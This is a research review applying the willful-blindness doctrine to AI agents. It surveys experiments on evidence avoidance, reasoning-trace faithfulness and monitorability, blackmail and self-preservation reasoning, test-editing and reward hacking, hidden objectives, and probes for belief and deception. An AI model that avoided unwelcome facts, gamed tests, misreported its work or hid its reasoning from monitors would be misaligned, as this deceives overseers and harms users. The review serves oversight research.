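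| Model | Free, no duty | Free, with a duty that may delay or cancel the project | 60 points, no duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 32% |

The cost made every model less likely to inspect the evidence. The duty had a large effect only on o3, which declined free evidence in 60% of runs. When the prompt kept the duty but dropped the sentence about delay or cancellation, o3's inspection rate rose to 86% and Sonnet's to 96%. Tafveez concludes that the effect comes mostly from the threat of losing the launch rather than from the duty itself, and that this weakens the case for strategic ignorance.

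That conclusion makes sense if strategic ignorance means avoiding a duty. But the distinction matters less under the *Global-Tech* test. A seller who keeps a mechanic away from a car because finding a cracked frame would end the sale can be willfully blind even if he doesn't object to the duty to disclose it.

Given the payoffs, o3 might have been better off not looking. Suppose problems cause failures rarely enough that *q* is below 0.4. A model that can ignore what it finds loses nothing by reading a free report. But if finding a problem means cancellation, the value of looking is *p*(250*q* − 100), which is negative, because the model would cancel a launch that would probably have succeeded. So o3 may have been calculating correctly, but it would still have been avoiding a fact because learning it would force it to cancel.

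This is the closest any SAFE result comes to the previous section's definition of deliberate avoidance. The evidence was free, and o3 always looked at it when it could do as it liked with the result, but often didn't look when bad news would have consequences. However, the reported 40% combines scenarios with different probabilities of a problem, so it doesn't show whether o3 avoided the evidence when it had reason to think a problem was highly probable. Tafveez also chose some of the 50 scenarios because models had inspected less in them before, so the percentages don't estimate how often models would avoid evidence in general.

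GPT-5.5 and Opus showed the opposite effect when they lost 60 points for looking. Adding the duty that might cancel the project raised GPT-5.5's inspection rate from 33% to 55% and Opus's from 72% to 96%. Tafveez suggests that the language of obligation made inspection look like a required procedure, though the experiment did not test this explanation separately.

### The reasons models gave and the changes that moved them

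Tafveez tested which factors could change a model's decision to skip the evidence by editing one feature of the scenario and asking the model again. Models switched to inspecting the evidence in 91% to 100% of cases when it became free, and in 79% to 100% when the possible problem became more serious. Raising the problem's probability to 70% changed only 9% of o3's decisions, 19% of GPT-5.5's and 30% of Sonnet's, but 66% of Opus's.

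o3 was again the exception on duties. Removing the duty to fix problems made it inspect in 64% of its 25 cases, compared with 8% of Sonnet's 25 and none of GPT-5.5's 23. Opus had no eligible cases because it never skipped inspection when it had that duty. All of these cases began with a decision to skip, so the figures show which changes can reverse that decision, but not how often each factor causes a model to skip.

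The models' explanations did not reliably identify these factors. Sonnet mentioned the higher probability in at least 92% of its new explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. When a report the model could look for replaced vague background materials, 48% to 80% of decisions reversed, but only 20% to 68% of explanations mentioned the change. Tafveez notes that a number is easier to mention than a change of wording, so models may not be especially poor at noticing presentation.

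A second AI model labeled at least 99% of the explanations for skipping as "expected value", the category for weighing costs and benefits, and none as "strategic ignorance". The coding rules partly account for this. An explanation for inspecting counted as expected value if it compared two things, and every prompt supplied numbers to compare. For skipping, the second model checked for strategic ignorance first, but applied that label only if the explanation presented not knowing as an advantage. Tafveez's example is "I'd rather not know", followed by a worry about being blamed for a delay.

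Two people independently coded a sample of 90 explanations and agreed with the second model more than 90% of the time, so that model seems to have applied the rules correctly. But the rules could not detect a motive that a model did not write down. An o3 explanation that weighed the risk of cancellation against the value of the report would count as expected value, even if o3 skipped the report because it expected bad news.

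SAFE is also an artificial test. The prompt states that evidence exists, what it costs and how likely it is to reveal a problem, and then asks for one decision. A payment agent gets no such list and has to realize on its own that opening a file might be worthwhile.

### Failing to look and going ahead anyway

The agents in *SEAM* had to notice for themselves that they might need more information. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The session is in a hot tub at 40 °C. According to a note elsewhere, Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and her midwife advised her to avoid water above 38 °C. No page contains both the tub's temperature and the midwife's advice, so the agent has to combine them to see the danger.

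In one version of each task, the note was in an email that nothing in the task pointed to. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash almost never opened it. A later build of the model, reasoning before it acted, opened the email in 48% of runs. It made the harmful booking in 14% of those runs and in 88% of the runs in which it did not open the email.

An agent that leaves this email closed is probably not avoiding anything. A hot tub is safe for most people, and nothing the agent has read suggests that Mei is pregnant, so it has no reason to think the booking will harm her. At worst it is negligent. Researchers could look for avoidance by comparing these runs with runs of a harmless twin of the task, in which the water is 32 °C. If agents opened the extra email less often when the water was hot, that would suggest the temperature discouraged them from looking. *SEAM* pairs every task with such a twin and records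 each page the agent opens, so researchers could make this comparison from its logs.

When the note was on a page the agent needed for the task, ten configurations of general-purpose models, mostly from Chinese developers, loaded that page in at least 99.3% of runs. But they still made the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before acting. The five configurations of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models made the harmful booking in at most 3.6% of runs, though three of them also left much of the harmless work undone.

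In 81% to 87% of the later DeepSeek build's harmful runs, the agent stated the conflict in its reasoning trace before confirming the booking. One agent noted that an MRI scan is dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, called this "a potential safety issue", and booked the scan. Agents that went ahead in this way almost always reported success without mentioning the danger.

These runs show something closer to knowledge than to willful blindness. The agent had read the critical fact and worked out what it meant, so it had nothing left to avoid learning. If a human assistant had written the same notes, a prosecutor would try to prove knowledge and would have little need for the willful blindness test in *Global-Tech*.

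But an agent that noticed a conflict while reading an email may have lost track of it by the time it confirmed the booking, because the software did not return a model's earlier reasoning to it on later steps. To test this, the researchers replayed runs of the earlier DeepSeek model up to the last page before the booking, then asked it whether the action should go ahead. When the note about the person was on that page, its answer was to stop in 29% of harmful tasks without extended reasoning and 45% with it, compared with between 2% and 14% when the note had appeared only in an earlier email.

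A model that had just said to stop usually stopped. With extended reasoning and the note on the page, only 14 of 66 such runs continued to the harmful booking. So some of the agents that wrote down a conflict and then went ahead had probably lost track of it. Losing track of a conflict is not willful blindness either, unless the agent arranged to forget it.

### Other experiments on models

Few other experiments directly test whether models avoid information. *SEAM* describes a related 2026 benchmark, CAVEAT, in which the environment's incentives conflict with the user's. For example, a shopping site may show the full price only on an item's own page. Agents in CAVEAT sometimes commit to a choice before settling a question that the available evidence could answer. This failure to check could come from haste as easily as from avoidance.

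The closest match to the human experiments is *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image* (Hua, 2026), a study registered in February 2026 by Tony Hua, who co-wrote the review. Hua plans to give a language model the hidden-payment game and let it reveal the payments for free. In a control condition, all the money goes to the decision-maker, so nobody else can be harmed. Hua will count the behavior as moral wiggle room only if the model both reveals payments less often when someone else could be harmed than in the control condition and makes more selfish choices when payments are hidden than when it sees them.

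The control is useful because a model that skips information in both conditions may just be skipping steps. Hua predicts that models will not avoid information, on the theory that people stay ignorant to preserve a moral self-image and that language models have none. But an agent might avoid information for another reason, such as to finish its task, and the game does not test for this. A negative result would therefore be weak evidence about payment agents.

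Hua's sample may also be too small. The plan starts with 40 runs per condition and stops there if every difference is below ten percentage points. If a model revealed the payments about 80% of the time, a true difference of ten points between two conditions would fall below that cutoff nearly half the time. The AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists record experiments in advance, shows that Hua amended the plan in March to add human players, some of whom will play versions in which fairness costs more or selfishness does more harm. The registration contains no results.

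### An experiment that would isolate avoidance

None of these experiments combines free evidence, an agent that thinks the bad news is highly probable, and a design that varies only how unwelcome that news is. An experiment with the payment agent could combine all three.

Each run would use the same suspicious invoice and the same file, which would contain the supplier's confirmed account number and a purchase order number that the agent could use but did not strictly need. A standing rule in every run would forbid the agent to pay if it finds fraud. In both conditions, an agent that finds fraud would hand the invoice to a colleague. The instructions would differ only in whether its task then counts as complete or failed.

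The model of deliberate avoidance in the previous section predicts when an agent will open a file that might reveal fraud. Suppose the agent's credence in fraud is 0.8, opening the file takes no effort, and the purchase order number in it is worth 3 to the agent. Catching fraud is worth 2, and failing the task is worth −10. If the task counts as complete whether or not the agent finds fraud, opening the file has an expected value of 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6, so the agent opens it. If finding fraud means the task fails, the expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8 exceeds the 4.6, so the agent leaves the file shut.

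An agent would behave the same way in both conditions if it never thought of the file, opened as few files as possible, or had a trained reflex against opening files when an invoice looks suspicious. A consistent difference between the conditions would be much harder to explain without avoidance.

Skipping the file should take as much effort as opening it, as with Larson and Capra's folders, so the agent would have to call one of two tools, "open" or "skip". The two sets of instructions should be the same length and sound equally official, since obligation language made GPT-5.5 and Opus inspect more in SAFE. Researchers should also use separate copies of the agent to measure how likely it thinks fraud is. With other copies, they could test whether the agent minds failing by checking whether it would give up a small reward to have its task count as complete. If it would not, the bad news is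 not unwelcome, and the experiment cannot show whether the agent avoids unwelcome news.

With 100 runs in each condition, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points, so a fall in the opening rate from 90% to 70% would be well beyond chance. Researchers should then repeat both conditions with an ordinary invoice. At a credence of 0.05, the avoiding agent in the example expects to lose only 0.5 by opening the file, so it should open it in both conditions. If the threat of failure still lowers the opening rate, the agent may be hurrying or reacting to the word "failed", and the result with the suspicious invoice would not be good evidence of avoidance.

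Making the agent choose between "open" and "skip" also has the drawback of drawing attention to a file the agent might otherwise never have considered. The researchers could rerun the experiment with only the usual tools and no prompt to choose. The results would be noisier, since some agents would overlook the file, but the setup would be closer to how a payment agent works.

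## Reasoning traces as evidence

The experiments above compare many runs, but an investigator looking into a single payment usually starts with that run's log and reasoning trace. The trace could be evidence on both prongs of the test. The table lists invented sentences from a payment agent's trace and what each would suggest if it accurately described the agent's state.

| Sentence in the trace | Belief prong | Avoidance prong |
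|---|---|---|
| "The bank details changed the day before payment is due, so this is very likely theft." | Strong support | No support |
| "Something about this invoice looks off." | Weak support, since it names neither theft nor a probability | No support |
| "If I open the supplier's file I may have to stop the payment, so I'll go ahead without it." | Some support, since the agent expects possible bad news | Direct support |
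| "The task doesn't need the supplier's file." | No support | Some evidence against avoidance |

Agents put incriminating facts in writing. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models 20 small coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. An agent cheated if it edited the tests or wrote code to pass the contradictory one. Two Claude models never cheated, but GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek models cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of episodes, respectively. They recognized the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly disclosed it in only 27%. Anyone who read only the agents' reports would have missed most of the evidence that they knew about the conflict.

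An agent can recognize a conflict, however, without thinking that it is doing wrong. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority, the models stopped cheating in all 280 episodes, so some of them may have thought the user mainly wanted the tests to pass. *BAITBENCH* (2026) found a similar ambiguity in machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. In 404 of the 681 runs in which agents exploited a shortcut, they named it or questioned whether it was valid. But in 291 runs they named the shortcut and presented it as a success.

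### How a trace differs from a diary

If Sham had admitted in a diary to keeping information from the attorney, a jury would probably treat the entry as a confession, because people know a good deal about their own reasons and rarely write down something that could hurt them unless it is true. Neither point clearly applies to a language model. Developers reward models mainly for good results, so training favors text that tends to produce those results, whether or not it describes how the model decided. Models also learn from human writing, which has many guilty characters, so a model that writes "I'd rather not know" could be repeating a familiar phrase rather than reporting a motive.

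Unlike a diary entry, which is written after the events it describes, a trace also comes before the decision and can be part of how the model makes it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the trace to a scratchpad in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for a trace.) *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why models need a scratchpad. A model computes each word through a series of layers, and it can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it down and reading it again. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, although the incriminating part may not.

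A trace is less trustworthy than a diary as a description of motives, but it may be closer to the decision. Researchers call a trace faithful to the degree that it reports the factors that caused the decision. Monitorability is how accurately a reader can use the trace to predict some property of what the agent did, such as whether it cheated. A trace that leaves out a cause can still contain enough for a careful reader to work out what happened.

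### Hints that models use without mentioning

The usual test of faithfulness adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If the model chooses A much more often with the hint, the hint has influenced its answers, and researchers can check whether the traces mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that models often used hints without mentioning them.

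In *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, Dhoot (2026) ran a similar test on 11 newer models, using questions that each model could at least sometimes answer correctly without help. Every model followed simple hints without mentioning them, and did so more often than chance would explain. The excess was 3 percentage points for two of the models and 38 points for GPT-5.5. Dhoot then disguised the hint as a small calculation that required the model to turn letters into numbers, add them and take a remainder. The excess fell to at most 5 points, and models that followed the hint wrote out the calculation. This replicates a 2025 result by Scott Emmons and colleagues, who had tested only Google's Gemini models.

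METR found the same pattern with mathematics problems that were too hard for the models. Each problem came with a clue to the answer, so a model that got it right had almost certainly used the clue. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complicated to use without written reasoning, and in only three of these did the model plausibly omit both its main steps and any mention of the clue. METR's standard was lenient. A model that showed the calculation passed even if it claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream. Under a stricter standard that required the model to acknowledge the clue, traces were unreliable even for complex clues. But another model that read only the problem, the trace and the answer identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't.

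These results are less reassuring for the invoice case than they seem. Recognizing that new bank details may mean fraud and leaving a file unopened require no calculation, so an agent could do both without writing about them, as the models did with simple hints. More elaborate avoidance, such as briefing a second agent on everything except the new account, seems more likely to require some written planning.

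Models often mentioned a hint even when they could have used it silently. In Dhoot's larger set of puzzles, no model concealed its use of a hint in more than 30% of cases for any type of puzzle. Dhoot finds this encouraging but cautions that training could remove openness that a model doesn't need for its task.

### When the task needs written reasoning

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, showed that a model may need written reasoning to reach an answer and still leave out something that influenced it. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about each patient. They then removed one fact at a time, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model reached the right diagnosis. If it is right with probability *p*₁ when the fact is present and *p*₀ when it is missing,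 the share of correct answers that depended on the fact is at least

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex and 40% without it, at least a fifth of its correct answers depend on sex. In the experiment, an average of at least 19% of correct answers depended on sex, and at least 24% on an entry about the hormone thyroxine. These averages cover only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without a reasoning trace. The model almost never gave either fact as a reason in its traces.

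One possible explanation is that the model used its trace for the rest of the diagnosis and considered the patient's sex only at the end. To test this, the researchers took traces written without the fact, found the point where the model had settled on an answer, and inserted the fact there. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence had passed through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention the fact. Bürger and colleagues suspect that a factor will appear in the trace if the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it, but they have not tested this, and none of their models had more than 31 billion parameters.

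In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how an unmentioned factor can gradually influence a trace. They took 40 traces in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it, and gave the same model longer and longer portions of each trace without the hint. The model became steadily more likely to give the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The model also wrote "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, 30% less frequently when it had a hint.

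Suspicion could affect a payment agent in the same way. The agent might never write a reason for leaving the file shut, but might write "let me check" less often when it expects bad news. An investigator could find this only by comparing traces from suspicious and ordinary invoices. If copies of the agent leave the file shut for 80% of suspicious invoices and 60% of otherwise identical ordinary ones, then by the formula above, suspicion accounts for at least a quarter of the unopened files in the suspicious group, although the formula does not identify which ones.

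Some researchers think that critics make too much of such omissions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model has to compress a vast amount of parallel computation into a few sentences, so an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that traces are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation. The distinction between incomplete and false matters for willful blindness because a suspicion that appears in an incomplete trace is still evidence that the agent had it, but the absence of one is poor evidence that the agent suspected nothing.

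### An incriminating sentence that changed nothing

A trace can also contain an incriminating sentence that had no effect on the agent's actions. Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which models can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. The models' traces sometimes include sentences that look like a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

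The researchers tested this by removing the sentence and having the model rewrite the rest of the trace, 100 times for each sentence. Models often bring back an idea after it is removed, so the researchers kept removing it until it stopped reappearing. Self-preservation disappeared after about one to four removals, and its absence hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. The decision seemed to come from noticing the leverage and planning how to use it, with the talk of survival added as a justification.

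An investigator could apply the same method to the sentence "If I open the supplier's file I may have to stop the payment, so I'll go ahead without it":

1. Restore the agent to the moment just before it wrote the sentence, with the same invoice, files and tools.
2. Keep the sentence in one set of copies and let them continue.
3. Have another set write a new sentence in its place, and keep only the runs in which the idea never comes back.
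4. Compare how often the copies in each set open the file.

If 10% of copies open it with the sentence present and 60% open it with the sentence absent, the written reason contributed to the decision. If the figures are 10% and 12%, the reason probably contributed little. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which also compares runs with and without a sentence, warns that the estimates become unreliable when only a few of the new sentences, say fewer than ten, differ in meaning from the original. This could easily happen with an agent that almost always writes the same thing.

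Researchers have edited reasoning traces since at least 2023. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early tests on Claude models in which researchers cut traces short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased them. Writing a replacement sentence by hand is simpler than having the model write it, but if a handwritten edit changes nothing, the original sentence may still have mattered, because models tend to ignore or correct text that doesn't fit their train of thought. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect, while sentences with similar meanings that the model had written itself sometimes eliminated blackmail entirely.

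A sentence that fails the deletion test can still be true. Sham's imaginary diary would have been excellent evidence even though it would have had no effect on his decision. The same internal state could cause an agent both to write that it fears what is in the file and to leave the file shut. Deleting the sentence would not change the decision, because the state would remain. The test shows whether writing the sentence helped cause the decision, which is a narrower question than whether the agent had that reason.

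This limitation matters more for avoidance than for belief. A written suspicion can be evidence of belief without causing anything, provided the agent writes such suspicions when the signs of fraud are strong and not when they are weak. The avoidance prong, however, requires the motive to have caused the omission. If deleting the written motive makes no difference to the omission, an investigator would have to test for the motive by changing what the agent expects to find in the file.

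### A clean trace from an agent that avoided the fact

A trace may contain nothing incriminating because the agent never wrote down what influenced it, as with the patient's sex. It may also contain long reasoning toward a conclusion the agent was going to reach anyway. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and Howe and Carroll produced it in a small model, Llama 3 8B (*The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, 2025).

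In one version, training rewarded the model for recommending immediate payoffs over larger delayed ones, and the model was then told to favor long-term benefit. In another, training rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, and it was then told to weigh the risks. As training went on, the model followed the later instructions less often and increasingly reinterpreted them to fit what it had learned to do. In one trace, the model justified writing a racist essay by reasoning that it would make people angry and so help the fight against racism.

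The reasoning misled another copy of Llama 3 8B that was checking for violations. In a growing number of cases, this monitor flagged the violation when it saw only the answer, but approved the answer when it also saw the trace. A more capable monitor was misled in at most two of about 60 cases. The study doesn't show how common the problem is in commercial systems, because it used one small model, trained only on data that conflicted with its later instructions, and ran each experiment once.

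As Howe and Carroll point out, motivated reasoning can be faithful. A payment agent rewarded for finishing might write that the supplier is a long-standing partner, that companies change banks all the time and that the file is probably out of date. If those thoughts did lead it to pay, the trace accurately reports a biased process. One way to expose the bias is to reverse the facts and see whether the agent finds new reasons to pay. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a similar test, in which researchers ask logically contradictory questions and look for different arguments that reach the same answer. If the agent dismisses an old file as out of date and a new one as not yet approved, it is probably choosing its reasons to justify paying.

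Motivated reasoning also complicates the belief prong, because an agent that argues itself out of a suspicion may no longer think fraud highly probable by the time it pays. Investigators could restart copies of the agent from the beginning and end of the trace and measure each copy's credence in fraud. A fall from 0.8 to 0.3 with no new evidence would suggest that the agent had reasoned its suspicion away. The *Global-Tech* test does not clearly cover this, since the Court wrote about avoiding a fact rather than arguing against a belief, but it resembles the mental avoidance that Posner described.

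### Asking the agent afterward

An investigator can also question the agent after it acts, although it may lie. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to make such answers more honest. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer had been correct. They then gave it longer tasks with an objective it had to keep secret, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more.

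When questioned, the original model always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model almost always admitted having one, and confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had none. The trained model averaged 0.98 and the original model 0 on a scale that combines missed and false confessions, where 1 is perfect. Longer questioning recovered 28% to 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the task. The training did not stop the model from pursuing hidden objectives.

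But the model was reporting a hidden objective that it could still read in its instructions, whether or not it had achieved it. An agent's instructions don't normally include a motive for leaving a file unopened, and the agent may not have access to its earlier reasoning, as in the *SEAM* experiments. If asked a day later why it didn't open the file, it may have to guess from the log, as the investigator does. Its answer would be more useful if the researchers had first tested the agent on avoidance they had induced themselves, which Li and colleagues did not do. They also found that questions about harm worked less well than direct questions about hidden objectives.

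### Why penalizing incriminating thoughts destroys evidence

Suppose a developer reads in its agent's reasoning that the agent leaves files unopened to avoid bad news, and starts penalizing it in training for writing so. Training will then favor any change that makes those sentences rarer. The agent might start opening the files, or it might keep leaving them unopened and stop writing down why. The second change may well be easier to learn, because the agent still completes its payments and gets the reward for them. Howe and Carroll cite work by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which models penalized for the content of their reasoning learned to obscure it.

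Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of runs with an unopened file involve deliberate avoidance. Before the penalty, avoiding agents write down an incriminating reason in 60% of runs, and other agents write something similar in 2%. A clean trace, meaning one without such a statement, then lowers the probability of avoidance from 20% to about 9%. If the penalty reduces the rates of incriminating statements to 3% and 0.1%, a clean trace leaves the probability at almost 20%, so it provides almost no evidence of innocence. An incriminating statement would still raise the probability to 88%, but investigators would hardly ever find one.

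Rewarding agents for confessing has the opposite risk. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* warns that developers might train models to mention hints rather than to report what drove their decisions. An agent trained that way could fill its traces with admissions that had nothing to do with what it did.

Traces can also become less informative from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to violate safety restrictions overall. An investigator should still find a clean trace from Astra less reassuring than one from Sol, and would need to measure how often each new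 model writes down its reasons.

### What a trace can prove for each prong

A trace can come close to proving the belief prong. The best evidence would be a sentence, written before the payment, in which the agent explicitly says theft is very likely. The agent would have to be one that writes such sentences only when the signs of fraud are strong, and it must not have changed its mind before paying. A vaguer phrase shows that the agent noticed something, but investigators would still need bets or similar measures to estimate its credence.

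On the avoidance prong, an agent's written reason for not opening a file is usually only a starting point for investigation. It becomes strong evidence if the agent opens the file much more often once that reason is removed, and stronger still if copies of the agent also open it when they have grounds to expect good news. Without either result, the written reason might be a borrowed phrase or a justification added along the way.

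A trace that mentions no suspicion and no motive for avoiding the facts cannot disprove either prong of the test, but it is some evidence against them if the model is known to write down its suspicions and motives under similar conditions. In the original invoice case, the agent wrote that the change of account looked suspicious but wrote nothing about the supplier's file. Its trace is therefore fair evidence that it suspected fraud, but does not show how strongly it suspected fraud or why it never opened the file.

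## Internal representations as evidence

A trace can leave out a suspicion that affected an agent's decision, but investigators might still be able to detect it in the model's activations. They need access to the model itself, which usually means working with the developer or using an open-weight model that anyone can download. They can then look for signs of suspicion in the activations, or alter the activations and see whether the agent behaves differently.

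### How a probe works

Researchers train a probe on examples whose answers they know. Suppose a model computed only two numbers for each word it read, instead of the thousands a real model computes, and researchers recorded them as it read two forged invoices and two genuine ones.

| Invoice | Activations | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Forged | (4, 3) | 4.8 |
| Forged | (6, 5) | 7.6 |
| Genuine | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
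| Genuine | (3, 0) | 1.8 |

The forged invoices average (5, 4) and the genuine ones (2, 0), a difference of (3, 4). Dividing this difference by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The probe's score for an invoice with activations (*a*, *b*) is therefore

0.6*a* + 0.8*b*.

The forged invoices score 6.2 on average and the genuine ones 1.2, so the researchers might put the cutoff halfway between, at 3.7. A new invoice with activations (4, 2) scores 2.4 + 1.6 = 4.0, so the probe classifies it as forged.

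Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used this method in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* to test whether six open-weight models represent being evaluated. They computed the direction from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other telling it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Other researchers fit the weights by logistic regression, which converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, or use a small neural network as the probe.

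The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1. AUROC does not depend on a cutoff, but an investigator needs a cutoff to decide whether a particular score counts as suspicion. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which compares ways of detecting lies, uses AUROC as its main measure but acknowledges that lie detectors used in practice need strict limits on false positives.

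### Information an agent has but may not use

The score of 4.0 shows that the new invoice resembles the forged ones in some way that affects the activations, but the resemblance might be trivial. If both forged invoices contained the words "new bank details" and neither genuine one did, the probe may have learned to detect those words.

Even when a probe detects the right information, the agent may not be using it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on an agent that had to collect a key and unlock a door in a small grid. Before the agent started reasoning, the probes identified whether it held the key in every test case, which is unsurprising because the prompt stated it. The agent still made poor moves, and in three cases it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall. The researchers could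 redirect the agent by giving it reasoning text from a different decision, but editing its activations during reasoning had much less effect.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a similar gap. Researchers trained a probe to predict from a model's activations which animal it would name in its next sentence. They then replaced those activations with ones from a prompt that led to a different animal. If the model had been using that information as a plan, it should have named the other animal, but it seems not to have done so.

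A probe that detects a representation of fraud risk in the payment agent would therefore show that the information was present, but not that the agent suspected fraud. Similarly, finding a copy of the patent in Pentalpha's filing cabinet would not show that Sham had read it.

### What would make a representation a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for treating an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

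A probe is accurate if its readings are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein reason that true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. In the invoice case, suspicion readings should be high for obvious forgeries and low for routine bills. This is a test of the probe rather than the agent, because the belief prong doesn't require the agent to be right about the disputed invoice. The probe should also give a low reading when a skillful forgery has fooled the agent. If it gives high readings for forgeries that the agent shows no other sign of suspecting, it may be detecting forgery rather than suspicion.

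A coherent representation gives consistent readings for related statements. If the reading for "this account belongs to a thief" is high, the reading for "this account does not belong to a thief" should be low, and rewording either statement should barely change its reading. Early probes failed this test. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that their probe had high accuracy on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but Levinstein and Herrmann found that its accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added sentences containing "not". Incoherent readings would leave it unclear, for the belief prong, what the agent suspected or whether it suspected anything.

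Uniformity requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects. This matters because investigators would train a probe on invoices they understand and apply it to one they don't. They could accept a probe that works only on payments if it works equally well on payments unlike those it was trained on.

The last requirement, use, is that the representation guides the model's behavior as a belief would. Researchers can test this by changing the representation and observing the output. If they raise the payment agent's apparent suspicion, it should become more likely to warn someone, hold the payment or bet on fraud. Without such effects, the reading would be poor evidence of a subjective belief even if it were accurate, coherent and uniform.

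Investigators can check readings of a model's internal representations against its bets, since Smolin and Wilder found that the best models bet much as their stated probabilities imply. Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because they doubted that behavior alone could reveal a model's beliefs, noting that a model cannot collect its winnings from a bet. Smolin and Wilder's finding makes that doubt look too strong.

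*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) uses a more practical definition. It counts a model as believing a statement if any of three conditions holds: the text the model has read contains clear evidence for the statement, the model affirms it once researchers remove any pressure to deny it, or the model's training required it to learn the statement. The first condition has the same weakness as presuming that an agent knows whatever it received. The second is more useful here. An investigator could tell copies of the payment agent that stopping the payment will not count against them, then ask how likely fraud is. If they call it very likely only after being told this, pressure to finish was probably distorting the original answer.

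### Probes for truth and deception

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect five types of truth, including facts about the world, logical inferences and facts within fiction. Each probe was nearly perfect on the type it was trained on, with an AUROC above 0.95, and worked well on the other four.

The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its earlier answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. This matters for willful blindness because a payment agent that plays down its suspicions to please its principal may be in a similar state. A probe also trained on sycophantic lies did detect them, so the model does represent the difference. However, the truth direction that worked across the most subjects did not best meet the requirement of use, because steering the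 model along it slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along directions specific to one type improved them.

Truth probes may also work less well for fraud, because detecting it often requires combining several facts. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that these probes transfer much less well when judging a statement takes even a few extra steps. A probe trained on statements such as "this account number is wrong" might miss a suspicion that the agent reached by comparing three emails.

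Hollinsworth and colleagues have some of the strongest results on detecting deception. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labeled by whether the model had knowingly said something false, and tested the probes on agents secretly pursuing a second task. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of agent tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agents' actions.

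In another test, two models gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal, but only one was lying. A probe detected 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. If only 1 denial in 100 were a lie, about three-quarters of the denials flagged by a probe with those error rates would be honest.

Other studies are less encouraging about transfer. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes on ten deception datasets and found an average AUROC of only 0.797, even when the best-matched probe for each dataset was chosen in hindsight. *Did you lie?* (2026) evaluated a probe whose average accuracy on lies and honest answers ranged from 68% on a small model to 93% on a larger one. The study could reproduce an earlier deception probe's published performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the described method and the released code in how the cutoff was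 set. The earlier probe's developers had noted that small choices, such as which layer to read, can greatly change how many lies it catches.

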